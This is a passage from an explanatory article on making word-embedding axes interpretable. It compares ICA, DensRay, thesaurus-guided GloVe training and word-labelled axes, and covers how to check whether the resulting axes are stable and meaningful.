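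Of the embeddings in their analysis, Qwen's static input embeddings are the closest to an ordinary word embedding. *King* and *queen* both have high values on a component labelled "Royal". *Queen* also has high values on components for women and for the letter Q, and *king* has a high value on one for the letter K. Some axes can therefore represent spelling, at least when a language model learns the embedding.

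In another test, a classifier had to recognise topics and other properties of text from only a few components. ICA did about as well as published sparse autoencoders and better than PCA. Liu and Han recommend ICA for a first look because it takes little compute, and sparse autoencoders for finer detail because they can have many more features than the model has axes.

### When ICA gives poor lists

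*Structure Retention in Embedding Spaces as a Predictor of Benchmark Performance* applies ICA to paired texts, such as questions and their answers. It fits 32 components to both sides together, then lists common words at the poles of the component on which the two sides differ most. For one model and a set of school science questions, one pole has *rope*, *worm*, *needle* and *meters*, which look like answers, and the other has *education*, *opinions*, *justice* and *educators*. The lists are also clear for English sentences paired with their Finnish or French translations, but not for news articles paired with their summaries or for pairs of contradictory statements.

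The amount of data probably explains much of this difference. Yamagiwa and colleagues warn that a search for non-Gaussian directions can find structure that isn't there when the vectors have many axes relative to their number. Their own ratio was 300 axes to 50,000 words, or 0.006. Here are the ratios for the paired texts, counting both sides of each pair:

| Texts | Number of texts | Components per text | Word lists |
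|---|---|---|---|
| Translations | 10,000 | 0.003 | clear |
| Science questions and answers | 1,874 | 0.017 | clear |
| Contradictory statements | 180 | 0.18 | unclear |
| Articles and summaries | 160 | 0.20 | unclear |

With so few texts, a handful of unusual ones can produce a non-Gaussian direction by chance. The kind of task may matter too, since the two datasets with unclear lists differ from the others in what separates their two sides.

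Rerunning ICA from different random starting points is a simple way to check whether a component is stable. The researchers did this eight times for four models and ten languages of the translation data. For two of the models, the component that separated the languages reappeared reliably in all ten languages. For the other two, it did so in nine and seven. In one of the exceptions, six runs produced one component and two produced another, so a single run could have given either. These results cover the most prominent component, and weaker ones may be less stable.

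*SCDTour* reduces the number of ICA axes by placing similar ones next to each other and merging neighbours. Axes can count as similar because their top words have similar vectors, because they matter equally for detecting changes in meaning, or through a mixture of both. With 20 merged axes and a mixture, the lists for *graft* still change from *pear*, *vine* and *tree* in the earlier period to *respiratory*, *chronic* and *infection* in the later one. Ordinary ICA with 20 components gives *exempt*, *extricate* and *exemption* for the earlier period. Every method fails with five axes, presumably because each axis has to combine too many unrelated themes. The evidence that lists are readable at 20 axes comes mainly from a few example words, and all of it is from English.

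### Starting from labelled words

Someone who already has a concept in mind can compute a direction for it instead of searching for one. DensRay, Dufter and Schütze's method, needs two groups of labelled words, such as positive and negative words. It computes a direction along which words from different groups should be far apart and words from the same group close together.

For each pair of words, let d be the difference between their vectors. DensRay builds a matrix A by summing ddᵀ over pairs from different groups and subtracting the sum over pairs from the same group, with a weight on each sum. The best direction is the unit vector q that maximises qᵀAq. This is the eigenvector of A with the largest eigenvalue, so a program can calculate it directly, without random starts. The other eigenvectors are the remaining axes. All the axes are at right angles to each other, so the cosines between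 words stay the same.

In the six-word embedding, suppose we label *wolf* and *lion* as animals and *bread* and *cheese* as food. With equal weights, the best direction is (axis 1 − axis 2)/√2, and the words have these values on it:

| iron | wolf | lion | bread | cheese | truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.64 | −0.64 | −0.64 | −0.71 |

The direction separates the labelled words perfectly, but *iron* ranks highest at the animal end. The labels only contrast animals with food, and *iron* happens to lie opposite the food words. Adding *iron* and *truck* to the labels as non-animals would give a different direction. A supervised axis therefore depends on both the concept and what the analyst chose to contrast it with.

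Because the label comes first, we can test it on words not used in the calculation. Dufter and Schütze did this for lists of positive and negative words in five languages and for a list of concrete and abstract English words. Across eight tests, DensRay's ranking of the unseen words had an average rank correlation of 0.58 with the human labels. A linear support vector machine, a standard classifier whose weights also define a direction, reached 0.62. Since the support vector machine is also simpler and more familiar, it is a reasonable default for a single concept.

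The test on unseen words is essential because, with 300 axes, some direction will separate almost any 300 words into two groups, however arbitrary the labels. Repeating the calculation with shuffled labels is also useful because it shows what score to expect by chance.

Dufter and Schütze also calculated a gender direction and removed it, which about halved the largest gaps between an occupation's cosine with *man* and its cosine with *woman*. Before removal, *registered_nurse* had a cosine of 0.12 with *man* and 0.33 with *woman*. Afterwards, the largest remaining gap for any occupation was 0.11, for *lawyer*, which was now closer to *woman*.

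### Training axes towards categories

An analyst can also assign the themes before training. Şenel, Utlu and colleagues (2018), in *Imparting Interpretability to Word Embeddings while Preserving Semantic Structure*, took 300 groups of words from Roget's Thesaurus, one for each axis of a GloVe model. They added a cost to GloVe's objective for every word in a group, and this cost shrinks as the word's value on the group's axis grows:

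g(x) = ½ e^(−2x) if x < 0.5, and 1/(4ex) otherwise

The loss falls steeply while a word's coordinate is small and levels off as it grows, so training pushes small coordinates up strongly and large ones only slightly. Because the loss depends on individual coordinates, the axes are no longer arbitrary.

Only 16,242 of the 287,847 words in the vocabulary belonged to a thesaurus group, but related words outside the groups also got high values on the matching axes. The axis for warfare, for example, has high values for *guerrilla*, *insurgency* and *mujahideen*, which are not in its group. These words have high values because they occur in contexts similar to those of the group's words, so they are evidence that the training text supports the theme. The group's own words don't provide that evidence, because the term added to the training objective raised their values.

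Şenel and colleagues also looked for bad axes. The list for taste starts with *polish*, *classical*, *taste*, *culture*, *corinthian* and *przeworsk*, with *kraków* and *warsaw* further down. This is probably because *polish*, in the sense of refinement, and *Polish* are spelled the same in lower case, so words close to *polish* in the embedding also rank high.

The new vectors matched SEMCAT's human-made categories much better than ordinary GloVe, SPINE or a factor-analysis rotation did, with no loss on standard language tests. This comparison favours the method somewhat, because the thesaurus and SEMCAT cover many of the same subjects. Since every axis has a theme from the start, the embedding is poorly suited to finding themes that the thesaurus lacks.

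### Axes named after words

The axes of *Word Equations* are also labelled with words from the start, although its vectors are sparse. Judges in its intrusion test found 80% of the intruders without seeing the axis's label and 84% when they saw it. The labels therefore help a little, but a judge who sees one can compare each word with it without having to find a shared theme.

An axis's name can also be misleading. In a classifier that recognises questions whose answer is a person, the axes for *poet* and *songwriter* have large positive weights, as one would expect. But the weight with the largest magnitude is negative and belongs to *wonder*, an axis that represents words like *how* and *why*, but not *who*. The name identifies the vector that defines the axis, but we still have to read the list to learn which words it represents.

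### Choosing by aim

To explain a linear classifier already trained on dense vectors, we can convert its weights to the new axes along with the vectors. If a matrix B converts the vectors, multiplying the old weights by B⁻¹ gives the new weights and leaves the predictions the same. Centring the vectors only changes the constant term. With whitened ICA axes, the new weights can also be compared with each other, because every axis has the same variance. A new classifier trained on word-labelled axes may be easier to read, but it doesn't explain the old one.

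| Aim | Axes to try first | Check | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploring a corpus | ICA, reading the pole with the longer tail first | Run ICA from several random starts and keep the axes that return | Chance themes when there are few vectors |
| Testing one concept | A direction from labelled words, by linear support vector machine or DensRay | Score unseen words, then repeat with shuffled labels | The direction reflects the choice of contrasting words |
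| Comparing models | ICA on each model separately, then matching the axes | Match again after randomly rotating one model's ICA axes | The best-matched axes are not typical |
| Explaining a classifier | ICA axes with converted weights | Change the values on an axis and see which decisions change | A large weight on an axis with a wrong label |
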